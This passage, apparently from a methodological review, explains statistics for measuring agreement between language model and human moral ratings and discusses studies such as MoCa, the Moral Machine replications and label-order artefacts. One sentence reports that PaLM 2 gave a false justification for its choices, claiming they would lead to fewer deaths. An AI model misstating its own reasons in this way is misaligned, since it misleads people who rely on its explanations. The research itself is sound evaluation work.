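Most studies compare the model with the average of many people, and averaging removes much of what makes individual ratings hard to predict. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the acts, meaning differences in the average that the whole population would give. The rest comes from personal taste, mood and slips of attention. If one rater's reliability is R₁, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

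Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

With R₁ = 0.3 and 50 raters, this is 15/15.7, or about 0.96. Now suppose a model tracks the population's true average perfectly. Its correlation with any human rating is the square root of that rating's reliability, so it correlates at about 0.98 with the average of the 50 raters and at about 0.55 with one of them. The model and its answers are the same in both cases. (A reliability of 0.3 is low but not outlandish. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings of interpretive texts had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55.)

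This matters most when a study compares the model with people's agreement among themselves. With the numbers above, two random raters correlate at 0.3, while one rater correlates with the average of the other 49 at about 0.54. A model that correlates with the human average at 0.45 would therefore look better than a person judged by the first figure, but worse than one judged by the second. Only the second comparison is fair, because it measures both the person and the model against an average of many raters.

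*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* compares the model's correlation with the mean of its 16 experts to the correlations in all 120 pairs of experts. It finds that the model aligns with the group better than single experts align with one another. The finding is true, but the comparison is unfair because a single expert would probably also align better with the group than with another expert.

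*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the result changes under a fair comparison, in which each person, like the model, is compared with a group median. Its raters judged computer code, not morals, but the same arithmetic applies to moral ratings. In one data set, nine students rated how readable short pieces of code were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, Mistral Large's agreement with the students' median rating was 0.28, while the students' agreement with one another was only 0.23. Comparing each student with the median of the other eight raised the human figure to 0.40. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, reached only 0.17 to 0.19.

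He and colleagues also found that studies can mislead when they single out contested cases, as studies of moral dilemmas often do. On the code summaries that most divided the human raters, GPT-4-turbo appeared to outperform people by 0.43. But selecting cases because these raters disagreed about them guarantees that the raters' agreement on those cases will be low. When they put a human rater in the model's place and used the remaining raters to select the cases, that person also appeared to outperform the others, by 0.39 to 0.48. A study with at least six raters can avoid this problem by using some of them to select the contested cases and the others to measure agreement.

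Averaging several models has a similar effect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models rated 150 items on a scale from 0 to 5. The models' average agreed with the students' average at 0.853, while individual models ranged from 0.596 to 0.816. A researcher who plans to use one model needs that model's own figure.

### Measuring the distance itself

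The most direct alternative to correlation is to subtract the human ratings from the model's. The mean signed error, (1/n)Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ), shows whether the model's ratings are too high or too low overall. In the five-act example it is zero, because the exaggerations cancel out. The mean absolute error, (1/n)Σ|mᵢ − hᵢ|, ignores the signs, so errors don't cancel, but it can't show which way the model errs. Dividing the mean absolute error by the length of the scale makes studies with different scales comparable. In the example, that gives 0.6/8, or 0.075.

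Errors can cancel between topics as well as between good and bad acts. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models and 247 people in the United Kingdom rate the harmfulness of 1,580 social stereotypes on a five-point scale. On average, the models rated the stereotypes only 0.11 points less harmful than people did. They rated stereotypes involving age, religion, immigration status, income and several other attributes 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, but rated those involving gender 0.12 points more harmful.

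#### Slope and intercept

The regression line m = a + bh describes how the model's ratings (m) change with the human ones (h). The slope b equals r times the ratio of the two standard deviations (the model's divided by the human one), and the intercept a is the model's expected rating for an act that people rate at zero. Perfect agreement requires a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and no scatter around the line. In the five-act example the slope is 1.33, which shows that the model exaggerates the human ratings.

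The slope is harder to interpret when r is below 1, because scatter flattens the line. In the example with two groups of acts, the model's ratings are exactly as spread out as people's, yet the slope is 0.95. A model that exaggerates can even have a slope of 1 if its ratings are noisy enough. It helps to report the two standard deviations alongside the slope, and to plot the points with the line of perfect agreement, as Le Jeune and colleagues do.

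#### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman proposed a measure of how far apart two readings of the same thing are likely to be. They take the difference for each case, then the mean d and standard deviation s of those differences, and calculate

d ± 1.96s

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should lie between these limits. For the peak flow meters, d was −2.1 and s was 38.8, so the limits are roughly −80 and +76 liters per minute. For the five invented acts, the limits are −1.55 and 1.55. Unlike r, the limits are in the units of the scale, so a psychologist can judge whether errors of that size would spoil an experiment.

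Bland and Altman also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two readings. For a model that exaggerates, the points on this plot slope upward, with negative differences for bad acts and positive ones for good acts, so a single pair of limits describes the errors poorly. For the seven real acts from Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's limits are −2.3 and 2.2, though none of its errors exceeds 1.3 points. The errors cluster around −1.2 for bad acts and +0.9 for good ones rather than following a bell curve. Limits calculated separately for each group would be much narrower. The limits are also estimates. In the peak flow meter comparison, which had 17 people, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45.

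A related measure is the share of cases in which two readings differ by no more than some tolerance c. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, calls this the probability of agreement and notes that 95% is a common threshold for treating two methods as interchangeable. The measure is easy to explain, but its value can depend heavily on c. In the five-act example, it is 60% for a tolerance of half a point and 100% for one point.

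#### Concordance and intraclass correlation

Some researchers want a single number like r that also falls when the ratings differ in height or spread. Lin's concordance coefficient, which dates from 1989, does this:

ρc = 2sₕₘ / (sₕ² + sₘ² + (h̄ − m̄)²)

Here sₕₘ is the covariance of the two sets of ratings, and sₕ² and sₘ² are their variances (all calculated here by dividing by the number of acts). It equals r multiplied by a correction factor that is 1 only when the means and variances match. For the five acts, ρc is 12/12.5, or 0.96. Adding 1 to every model rating lowers it to 12/13.5, or 0.89, while r stays at 1. (One rating is then 5, which is off the scale, but the arithmetic is the same.)

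A model that exaggerates everything by a third can still have a reassuring concordance of 0.96. The coefficient measures errors relative to the spread of the ratings, so a wide range of acts raises it, just as it raises r. Vallejos gives the formula ρc = 1/(1 + MSE/2sₕₘ), where MSE is the mean squared error and sₕₘ is the covariance. In the five-act example, the MSE is 0.5 and the covariance is 6. With the same MSE but a covariance of only 0.2, as might happen in a study of only mildly bad acts, ρc would be 0.44.

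The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is really a family of measures. It splits the variation in a table of ratings into three parts: differences between acts, differences between the raters' overall levels, and whatever remains. For n acts and k raters, the version that Li and colleagues use is

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

The terms MS_I, MS_R and MS_E are mean squares, the standard estimates of variation due to items, raters and leftover error. This version measures absolute agreement, so a model that is always one point too high gets a lower score. Without the last term of the denominator, the formula measures consistency, which a constant difference doesn't affect. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, list three further choices: whether the same raters scored everything,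 whether they represent a larger population of raters, and whether the result should describe one rater or the average of several. They warn that readers can't interpret an ICC without knowing these choices.

Li and colleagues' items included 25 from Scherrer and colleagues' survey of moral choices. On these, the models' average ratings and the students' average ratings had an ICC of 0.891, with a mean absolute error of just under half a point on the five-point scale. On open-ended questions for chatbots, the error was slightly smaller, but the ICC was only 0.517. Li and colleagues explain that the error can stay small even when the models miss differences between items, but the ICC then drops. The scale also affected the ICC, which was 0.843 when people and models rated the same moral items from 0 to 10.

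The following table shows these measures for the invented examples. The values for the two groups of acts are calculated assuming bell-shaped variation and a large number of acts.

| Measure | Five acts, exaggerated by a third | The same, with 1 added | Two groups, no order within them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Mean signed error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.6 | 1 | 0.79 |
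| Slope and intercept | 1.33 and 0 | 1.33 and 1 | 0.95 and 0 |
| Limits of agreement | −1.55 to 1.55 | −0.55 to 2.55 | −1.94 to 1.94 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The last column suggests that a better coefficient won't solve the problem. A model that can't order acts within either group scores 0.95 on all four coefficients. Its mean absolute error of 0.79 is more informative, but only when compared with a baseline. The crude rule that answers +3 or −3 would have a lower error, 0.56.

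### Differences too small to matter

A statistically significant difference can still be trivial, as in Bland and Altman's example of two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood. The methods differed by a statistically significant 0.42 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.70). But the limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 points, which Bland and Altman considered close enough for doctors to replace the old method with the new one.

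The reverse mistake is to treat a nonsignificant difference as proof of no difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misreadings in science. A result may be nonsignificant because the difference is negligible, or because the sample is too small or too noisy to reveal a large one.

Researchers can distinguish these situations with an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the smallest difference in either direction that would matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a procedure with two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is above the margin's lower limit, and the other tests whether it is below the upper limit. If both results are significant at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole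 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

Suppose an equivalence test uses a margin of a quarter of a point in either direction, and a model's mean signed error is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.10, the 90% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, and the model passes. With a standard error of 0.30, the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.54. The error is still far from significant, but the model fails because the data are also compatible with an error of half a point. Similarly, the adjusted gap on reworded items that Dillion, Liu and colleagues reported was not significant, but it would have failed an equivalence test with any margin below about one point.

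Researchers need to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterward they can always find one that the model passes. Some fields have a natural margin. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with back pain start to report feeling "slightly better" when their pain falls by 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale, and researchers can use that as the margin. Moral ratings have no such standard. The difference of 0.23 points that Dillion, Liu and colleagues found between two halves of their human sample is a reasonable candidate, although researchers who only need to separate mild wrongs from grave ones could use a larger margin.

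An equivalence test of the mean signed error also does not detect exaggeration. If the five-act pattern held over 500 acts, the model would easily pass.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

When people and models only answer yes or no, the obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which they give the same answer. The trouble is that two sources can agree often just because both nearly always give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

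κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each source's "acceptable" answers were spread at random across the scenarios. Suppose a model and a human majority each judge 90% of 200 scenarios acceptable and agree on 85% of the 200. By chance, both would answer "acceptable" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "unacceptable" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

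| | People: acceptable | People: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Model: acceptable | 165 | 15 |
| Model: not acceptable | 15 | 5 |

Kappa is low because the model labeled as unacceptable only five of the 20 acts that people did. That is a poor result for a system meant to flag wrongdoing, though 85% agreement makes it look good.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high if one answer is rare, a well-known weakness that Geijer and colleagues call the kappa paradox. They therefore advise against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms. If both sources in the table above had said yes half the time, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70 instead of 0.17. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.82 for the same table. Neither 0.17 nor 0.82 is the true level of agreement. Kappa is more relevant if the rare unacceptable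 acts matter most, but the four counts are more informative than either number and take little space to report.

Kappa doesn't show which way two sources disagree, so researchers should also compare how often each one answers yes. It applies to only two sources at a time; Krippendorff's alpha, which He and colleagues used, handles more raters and missing answers. For ordered categories such as "fine", "somewhat wrong" and "very wrong", a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, found that correlations between models and people tended to be slightly higher than weighted kappas, as expected, since correlation doesn't correct for chance agreement. None of these coefficients estimates how accurate each annotator is, but some Bayesian models of annotation do.

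### What correlation is good for

Bland and Altman called correlation "totally inappropriate" for judging whether one instrument can replace another. Many questions about moral judgment, however, are about how acts rank relative to one another. A psychologist may want to arrange 200 acts from worst to best before choosing a few for an experiment, or to test whether acts with vulnerable victims get harsher ratings. The model in the five-act example would work perfectly for both. Correlation ignores how high the ratings are and how widely they spread, which is an advantage here because people also differ in how freely they use the ends of a scale.

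Sometimes the distance between a model's judgments and people's can't be measured because the two share no units. The study of cultural variation described earlier scored some models by differences in log probability, which can be correlated with a survey's ratings of how justifiable divorce is but not subtracted from them. If only the order matters, Spearman's rank correlation is often a better choice than Pearson's r. It replaces each rating with its rank, so it doesn't fall when a model bunches its ratings toward the ends of the scale, as long as the acts stay in order. It does fall when a model gives many acts the same score, as in Grizzard's study.

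A high correlation also means that a simple correction might fix the ratings. Multiplying the model's five ratings by 0.75 makes them match the human ones exactly. But a researcher needs human ratings to find the 0.75, and that number also has to work for new acts. It would not have helped with reworded items such as running a marathon on the proper course, because multiplying by a positive number can't correct a rating with the wrong sign.

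The best measure depends on what the researcher wants to do with the model:

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Put acts in order from worst to best | Spearman's or Pearson's correlation | Compute it within good and bad acts too |
| Predict the average rating of an act | Mean absolute error | Compare it with the error of a simple rule and with the difference between two halves of the human sample |
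| Find out whether a model is too harsh, too lenient or too extreme | Signed errors for good and bad acts separately; slope and intercept | Errors can cancel; scatter flattens the slope |
| Know how far off a single rating may be | Limits of agreement, or the share of ratings within a tolerance | Errors may grow toward the ends of the scale |
| Compare several models on the same acts with one number | Lin's concordance or the ICC for absolute agreement | Both depend on the range of acts |
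| Show that a difference is too small to matter | Equivalence test | Fix the margin in advance |
| Compare a model with a typical person | Agreement of each with the average of the other people | Don't use agreement between pairs of people as the baseline |
| Compare yes-or-no verdicts | The four counts, with raw agreement and Cohen's kappa | Kappa falls when one answer is rare |
| Reproduce how opinion divides | Total variation distance between the shares of answers | Matching the average is not enough |

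## Experiments that vary the features of a scenario

To find out what a moral judgment depends on, psychologists write two versions of a story that differ in one feature, give each version to a different group of people, and compare the answers. Researchers can give a language model the same two versions and see whether its judgment shifts in the same direction as people's and by the same amount.

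Suppose 70% of people accept a rescue that kills a bystander as a side effect, but only 40% accept it when the bystander's death is the means of saving the others. Whether the death is a side effect or a means then changes acceptance by 30 percentage points. A model whose answer is yes 55% of the time for both versions matches people's average over the pair, even though this feature has no effect on its answers. A model whose answer is yes 50% of the time for the first version and 20% for the second is stricter than people on both, but the feature has the same 30-point effect.

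This kind of test is harder to pass than a comparison of overall verdicts. In everyday examples, the features that matter tend to occur together. Murders are usually intentional, do great harm and have victims who can't defend themselves, so a model that responded to only one of these features could still rate murder as worse than rudeness. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed shows whether that feature affects the model's judgment.

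The size of an effect also depends on the baseline rate. If a model already answers yes 95% of the time, adding a feature can raise that rate by only five percentage points, however much weight the model gives it.

### Experiments taken from psychology

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gathered 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, 144 about what caused an event and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. In one of the moral stories, a demolition expert sees a teenager about to accidentally set off an explosive charge and bring a building down on both of them and a crowd. The expert can prevent this only by dropping a cinderblock on the teenager's head, which will kill him. Of the people asked, 72% found this permissible.

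To compare overall verdicts, Nie and colleagues classed a story as "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. They sorted each model's answers in the same way and counted how often the classes matched. GPT-4 matched people most often, on 41.9% of the moral stories and 43.1% of the causal ones. GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model, matched on 26.6% and 34.4%. They conclude that overall alignment has improved with more recent models.

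The improvement is real on the causal stories but means little on the moral ones. People's answers put 29 of the 62 moral stories in the "ambiguous" class, so a rule that called every story ambiguous would have scored 46.8% and beaten GPT-4. The team also warns against comparing chat models, which had to name a class, with older models, whose probabilities it could read directly. One of those older models, text-davinci-003, had a correlation of 0.95 with people in the study by Dillion and colleagues, but its agreement on these moral stories was 20.2%. The two figures don't conflict, since this study used dilemmas instead of mostly clear-cut acts and scored them differently, but they show that the earlier correlation is weak evidence of agreement on hard cases.

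The team then measured the effect of individual features. Experts had marked each moral story for features such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the act required personal force (pushing someone, for example), and whether the victim would have died anyway. For each feature, the team took the average share of "yes" answers in stories with it and subtracted the average share in stories without it. Survey researchers call this difference the average marginal component effect.

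People found harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. People were less accepting of acts that used personal force, and among the models only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were too. People were more accepting of harmful acts that also saved the decision-maker, while text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned toward acts that benefited only others. Nie and colleagues point out that this last difference may be welcome, because a model has no life of its own to save.

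Such gaps may arise because the models failed to notice the features. The team gave text-davinci-002 some worked examples and asked it to identify the features of each story. It was right 70.9% of the time on the moral stories, which the team takes as a sign of strong ability. But each moral feature had only two options, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Missed features could therefore still explain part of the gap.

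The stories are another weak point because they came from different papers and their features weren't randomly assigned. If the stories with personal force also happened to have fewer lives at stake, some of the apparent effect of personal force would actually be due to the number of lives.

#### Eight experiments repeated with models

Repeating whole experiments avoids this problem because each experiment includes its own matched versions of a scenario. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. They collected 100 responses per model for most of the experiments.

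The best-known of these experiments describes a company chairman who approves a program purely for profit. He is told that it will harm the environment in one version and help it in the other, and both times he says he doesn't care about the effect on the environment. In the harm version, 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, while in the help version only 23% said he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro showed the same asymmetry more strongly. Every valid response called the harm intentional and none called the help intentional, a gap of 100 percentage points compared with 59 in people.

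The models matched people much better in some experiments than in others. GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96 for judgments about when deception is allowed, 0.92 for whether someone had broken a rule, 0.68 for causation and 0.58 for consent. These correlations are based on few data points. The one for consent uses nine averages, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.90.

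The consent experiment compared people who thought carefully before agreeing to something, people who could have done so but didn't, and people who were incapable of it. In the original study, participants rated the second group's consent as slightly more valid than the first group's (6.38 against 5.98). GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all rated it as less valid. The models' answer is a poor prediction of what people say, but it is arguably more sensible, and Almeida and colleagues note that it fits the standard view in law and medical ethics that valid consent must be autonomous.

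The experiment on causation shows most clearly that a model can reproduce a pattern in people's judgments and still correlate poorly with them. In one story, Billy and Suzy arrive at an office at the same time and set off a motion detector. In some versions, Billy's boss has told him to stay away. If the detector needs two people, participants call Billy more of a cause when he has broken the rule than when he was allowed to be there. If one person is enough, they call him *less* of a cause when he has broken it. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed the same reversal, though the difference in the one-person case was too small to be certain. GPT-4 called the rule-breaker more of a cause in both cases. Yet of the four models, GPT-4 had the highest correlation with people's judgments, and Claude 2.1 had the lowest, at −0.01, despite showing the reversal the experiment was designed to find.

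The models often exaggerated human biases in the other experiments too. One of these tested hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a risky act more harshly once it has turned out badly. The largest effect of a bad outcome on people's ratings was 0.83 standard deviations, while the significant effects in the models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Part of the difference arises because the models' answers to a given question varied less than people's (an average standard deviation of 0.88 against 1.62), so the same gap in scale points is a larger effect when measured in standard deviations.

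The team acknowledges that it did not choose the experiments systematically, and the sampling temperature differed between models. The chairman story dates from 2003 and has appeared in many papers since, so leakage into the training data is a concern here too.

### Who a driverless car should spare

The Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018, asked the public which of two things a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In a typical question, the car either continues straight and kills three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerves into a barrier and kills its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

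*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) turned the Moral Machine dilemmas into a text-only test. A program generated 50,000 pairs of cases, choosing the details at random within certain limits. The pairs varied in nine attributes: the number of victims, their species (humans or pets), age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were obeying the law, and whether the car had to swerve. The model had to pick "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 received all the pairs, and GPT-4 received 10,000 because of the cost.

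For each attribute, the analysis computes how much more often the model spares those who have it than those who don't, the same kind of effect as in *MoCa*. An effect of 0.6 for species, for example, means that the model spares the humans in about 80% of the choices between humans and pets, and the pets in about 20%. The other details are chosen at random, so they should average out, which makes this a stronger design than a collection of existing stories.

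The nine effects form a profile, and the distance between a model's profile and the human one is

D = √Σ(mₖ − hₖ)²

Here mₖ is the effect of attribute k on the model's choices and hₖ is its effect on people's choices. A distance of 0 means the two profiles are identical. Because the formula squares the differences, an exaggerated preference adds as much to the distance as a reversed one when the gap is the same size. In later figures, GPT-4's preference for humans over pets was above 0.9, compared with 0.6 in human respondents, and its preference for fit people over unfit ones was −0.1, compared with 0.2. Both gaps are about 0.3, so they add about the same amount to the distance, even though GPT-4 and the respondents favored opposite groups only in the second case.

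By this measure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people and PaLM 2 was furthest from them. Most of the models favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. PaLM 2 slightly favored smaller groups, and when Takemoto asked for its reasons, its responses often included the false claim that its choice would lead to fewer deaths. GPT-4's preferences were mostly the same as people's but stronger, and Takemoto suggests that LLMs may tend to make more "uncompromising" decisions than people do.

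A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), extended the test to 52 models. The distance from people was 0.6 to 0.8 for the versions of GPT-4, 0.7 to 0.8 for Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 1.2 to 1.6 for most smaller Llama models. Among the 23 open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). Newer versions were not reliably closer, however. The distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1, and the GPT-4o models were somewhat further from people than GPT-4.

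The larger study also found exaggerated preferences in many models. GPT-4 exaggerated the preferences for humans over pets, for saving more lives (above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people), sparing women (0.4, compared with 0.1) and sparing those who obeyed the law (0.6, compared with 0.3).

These studies show that GPT-4's choices vary less than a crowd's, but not that it is more rigid than a typical person. The human figures combine many people's choices. If 80% of people always spared the humans and 20% always spared the pets, the human effect would be 0.6 even though each person was completely consistent. Similarly, the 82% who called the chairman's harm intentional were separate people, each giving one answer. The difference from the crowd could still matter in practice, because a single model might make the choice for thousands of cars.

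### When the labels decide the answer

Oh and Demberg repeated the Llama 2 part of the 2024 study with the original prompt and got nearly the same profile. They then made changes that should not affect a moral judgment. They put the label "Case 2" before "Case 1", swapped the outcomes while keeping the labels in order, and replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)".

With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always either picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly every preference in its profile reversed. The reversal was puzzling, because a model that always picks (B) regardless of content should show no preferences.

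The cause was the program that generated the pairs, which had not distributed the attributes evenly between the two cases. In pairs that tested the number of victims, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore spare the larger group 75% of the time, an effect of 0.5, even if group size had no influence on its choices. In pairs that tested species, choosing Case 1 spared the pets more often, by a similar margin. Two attributes were completely unbalanced. Passengers and pedestrians were each tied to one case label, as were swerving and staying on course, so any preference for a label would appear as a moral preference on those attributes.

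Oh and Demberg corrected the program and tested eight models on balanced pairs. The two versions of OLMo, a small open model, chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of the pairs, and many attributes had almost no effect on their choices. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B still had consistent preferences on several attributes, but many of the effects differed substantially from those in the original study.

They next put the balanced pairs to four open models in 16 forms, made up of eight wordings with each set of labels. Besides the swaps, the wordings changed the punctuation between sections, turned an instruction into a question, or asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving". (The last of these arguably changes the meaning.)

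| Model | Average share of changed answers, "Case 1/2" | Average share of changed answers, "(A)/(B)" | Same answer in all 16 forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.61% |

The last column makes the models look more inconsistent than they are, because giving the same answer 16 times is a strict test. A model that changed its answer in only 10% of the variants, independently each time, would pass for about 21% of the pairs. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers might have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated. But the first two columns also show serious inconsistency. Swapping the outcomes changed 78% of Mistral's answers under the "Case" labels, which means that it mostly chose the same label even though the victims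 had changed.

Some preferences were much more consistent than others. For pairs that differed in only one attribute, Oh and Demberg compared the answer to the original prompt with the answers to a variant under both sets of labels, and counted how often the three answers were not all the same. Random guessing would produce a mismatch 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's mismatch rate averaged 70% for gender, which is close to guessing, but 22% for the number of lives and 16% for humans versus pets.

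To check whether the models understood the task, Oh and Demberg also offered them a choice between killing pedestrians and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with "(A)/(B)". Llama 2 chose correctly 90% of the time with the first set and 51% with the second, no better than chance. So the larger model could follow the instructions, and its difficulty was specific to dilemmas. Oh and Demberg conclude that it lacks the ability to reason about moral dilemmas. A milder explanation also fits the results. If a model has almost no preference between sparing a man and sparing a woman, a trivial change can alter its answer. The same might be true of people who are close to indifferent, though the study did not test them.

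Their claim that earlier conclusions "cannot be upheld" is right for some results and too broad for others. The 2024 profile of Llama 2 must be discarded, along with the model's measured distance from human preferences. The findings about passengers, pedestrians and swerving must also be discarded for every model tested with the unbalanced pairs. These include PaLM 2's apparently strongest preference, which was for saving pedestrians. The follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto used the same prompts and describes its pairs as generated by the earlier method, so its results are open to the same doubt. It reported that an update to Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a strong preference for passengers (−0.7) into an equally strong one for pedestrians (0.7), but a change in which label the model favored could produce the same numbers. The link between model size and distance from human preferences may likewise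 partly reflect a stronger effect of labels on small models' answers.

However, a fixed preference for one label can't alone explain GPT-4's preferences for more lives and for humans over pets. Case 1 favored larger groups but also pets, so a label preference could produce effects of only about 0.5 on these attributes, and in opposite directions. GPT-4 had effects above 0.9 on both, in the direction humans prefer. Oh and Demberg didn't run their 16 prompts on GPT-4, so we don't know how well its weaker preferences would hold up.

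Their recommendations apply to any study that offers a choice between options. Researchers should balance every attribute across positions and labels, as psychologists do with human participants. They should also test several wordings, report how much the results vary, and confirm that a model's answers are stable before interpreting them as values. Balancing also helps with related effects such as yes-no bias, a tendency to answer "no" (or "yes") regardless of which option that answer stands for.

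### Adding context to a dilemma

A more recent experiment includes some of these precautions. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 of the hard cases from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues. Each case offers one action that breaks a moral rule and one that keeps it. Sauter and Schirmer had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each case, then reviewed the variations by hand.

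In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The variations keep the same two possible actions. The first spells out the benefit, adding that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The second adds emotion by describing a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. The third changes the relationship by making the hostages "your family".

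The researchers gave each of 22 models every version 60 times, ten times in each of the six question forms that Scherrer and colleagues had used. Averaging over the forms should cancel most of the order and wording effects that Oh and Demberg found. The context effect is the probability that a model chooses to break the rule in the variation minus the same probability in the original. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the stated benefit had the largest effect on average.

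For comparison, 132 people, mostly young and European, judged 20 of the dilemmas, seeing only one version of each. Their judgments shifted in the same direction as the models', but relationships had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by emotion (10.5) and the stated benefit (8.3). Sauter and Schirmer suggest that the models respond to explicit arguments while people rely on intuition, and note that the survey told people to go with their gut feeling. With only 20 dilemmas, the order of the three human effects is uncertain. Their confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 5 to 19 points for relationships and 4 to 13 for the stated benefit.

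The study compares models with people on two measures. *Base agreement* is the share of the 20 original dilemmas in which the model and people fall in the same class (keep the rule, break it, or ambiguous, as in *MoCa*). An agreement of 0.35 therefore means that they matched in seven dilemmas. *Sensitivity alignment* is the Spearman correlation between the model's 20 context effects and people's, calculated separately for each kind of variation. It is high if context moved the model most in the same dilemmas in which it moved people most, and it doesn't depend on whether the model is generally strict or lenient.

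| Model | Base agreement | Sensitivity: benefit | Sensitivity: emotion | Sensitivity: relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the two measures are "largely detached". Their main example is OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model that often disagreed with people about the original dilemmas but responded to benefits and emotion in much the same cases as they did. GPT-5.1 agreed with people more often about the original dilemmas, but its responses to context were almost unrelated to theirs.

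The full results for all 22 models suggest that base agreement and sensitivity to context are still connected, though loosely. Each model's average across the three sensitivity measures correlates with its base agreement at about 0.6. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement and the second-highest average sensitivity. The paper's appendix describes the measures as "partially decoupled", which is more cautious than the wording in the main text and seems more accurate. A model that agrees with people on the original cases is more likely to respond to context as they do, but the OpenHermes results show that one can't be inferred from the other.

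Noise also limits what the sensitivity figures can show. With 132 people spread over four versions, each version of a dilemma got about 33 answers. The standard error of a human context effect in a single dilemma is therefore around 12 points, as large as the average effect. A model could score well below 1 even if it responded exactly as the whole population would. And with 20 dilemmas, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.45 to differ significantly from zero. Only six of the study's 66 figures do, and two of those are for OpenHermes.

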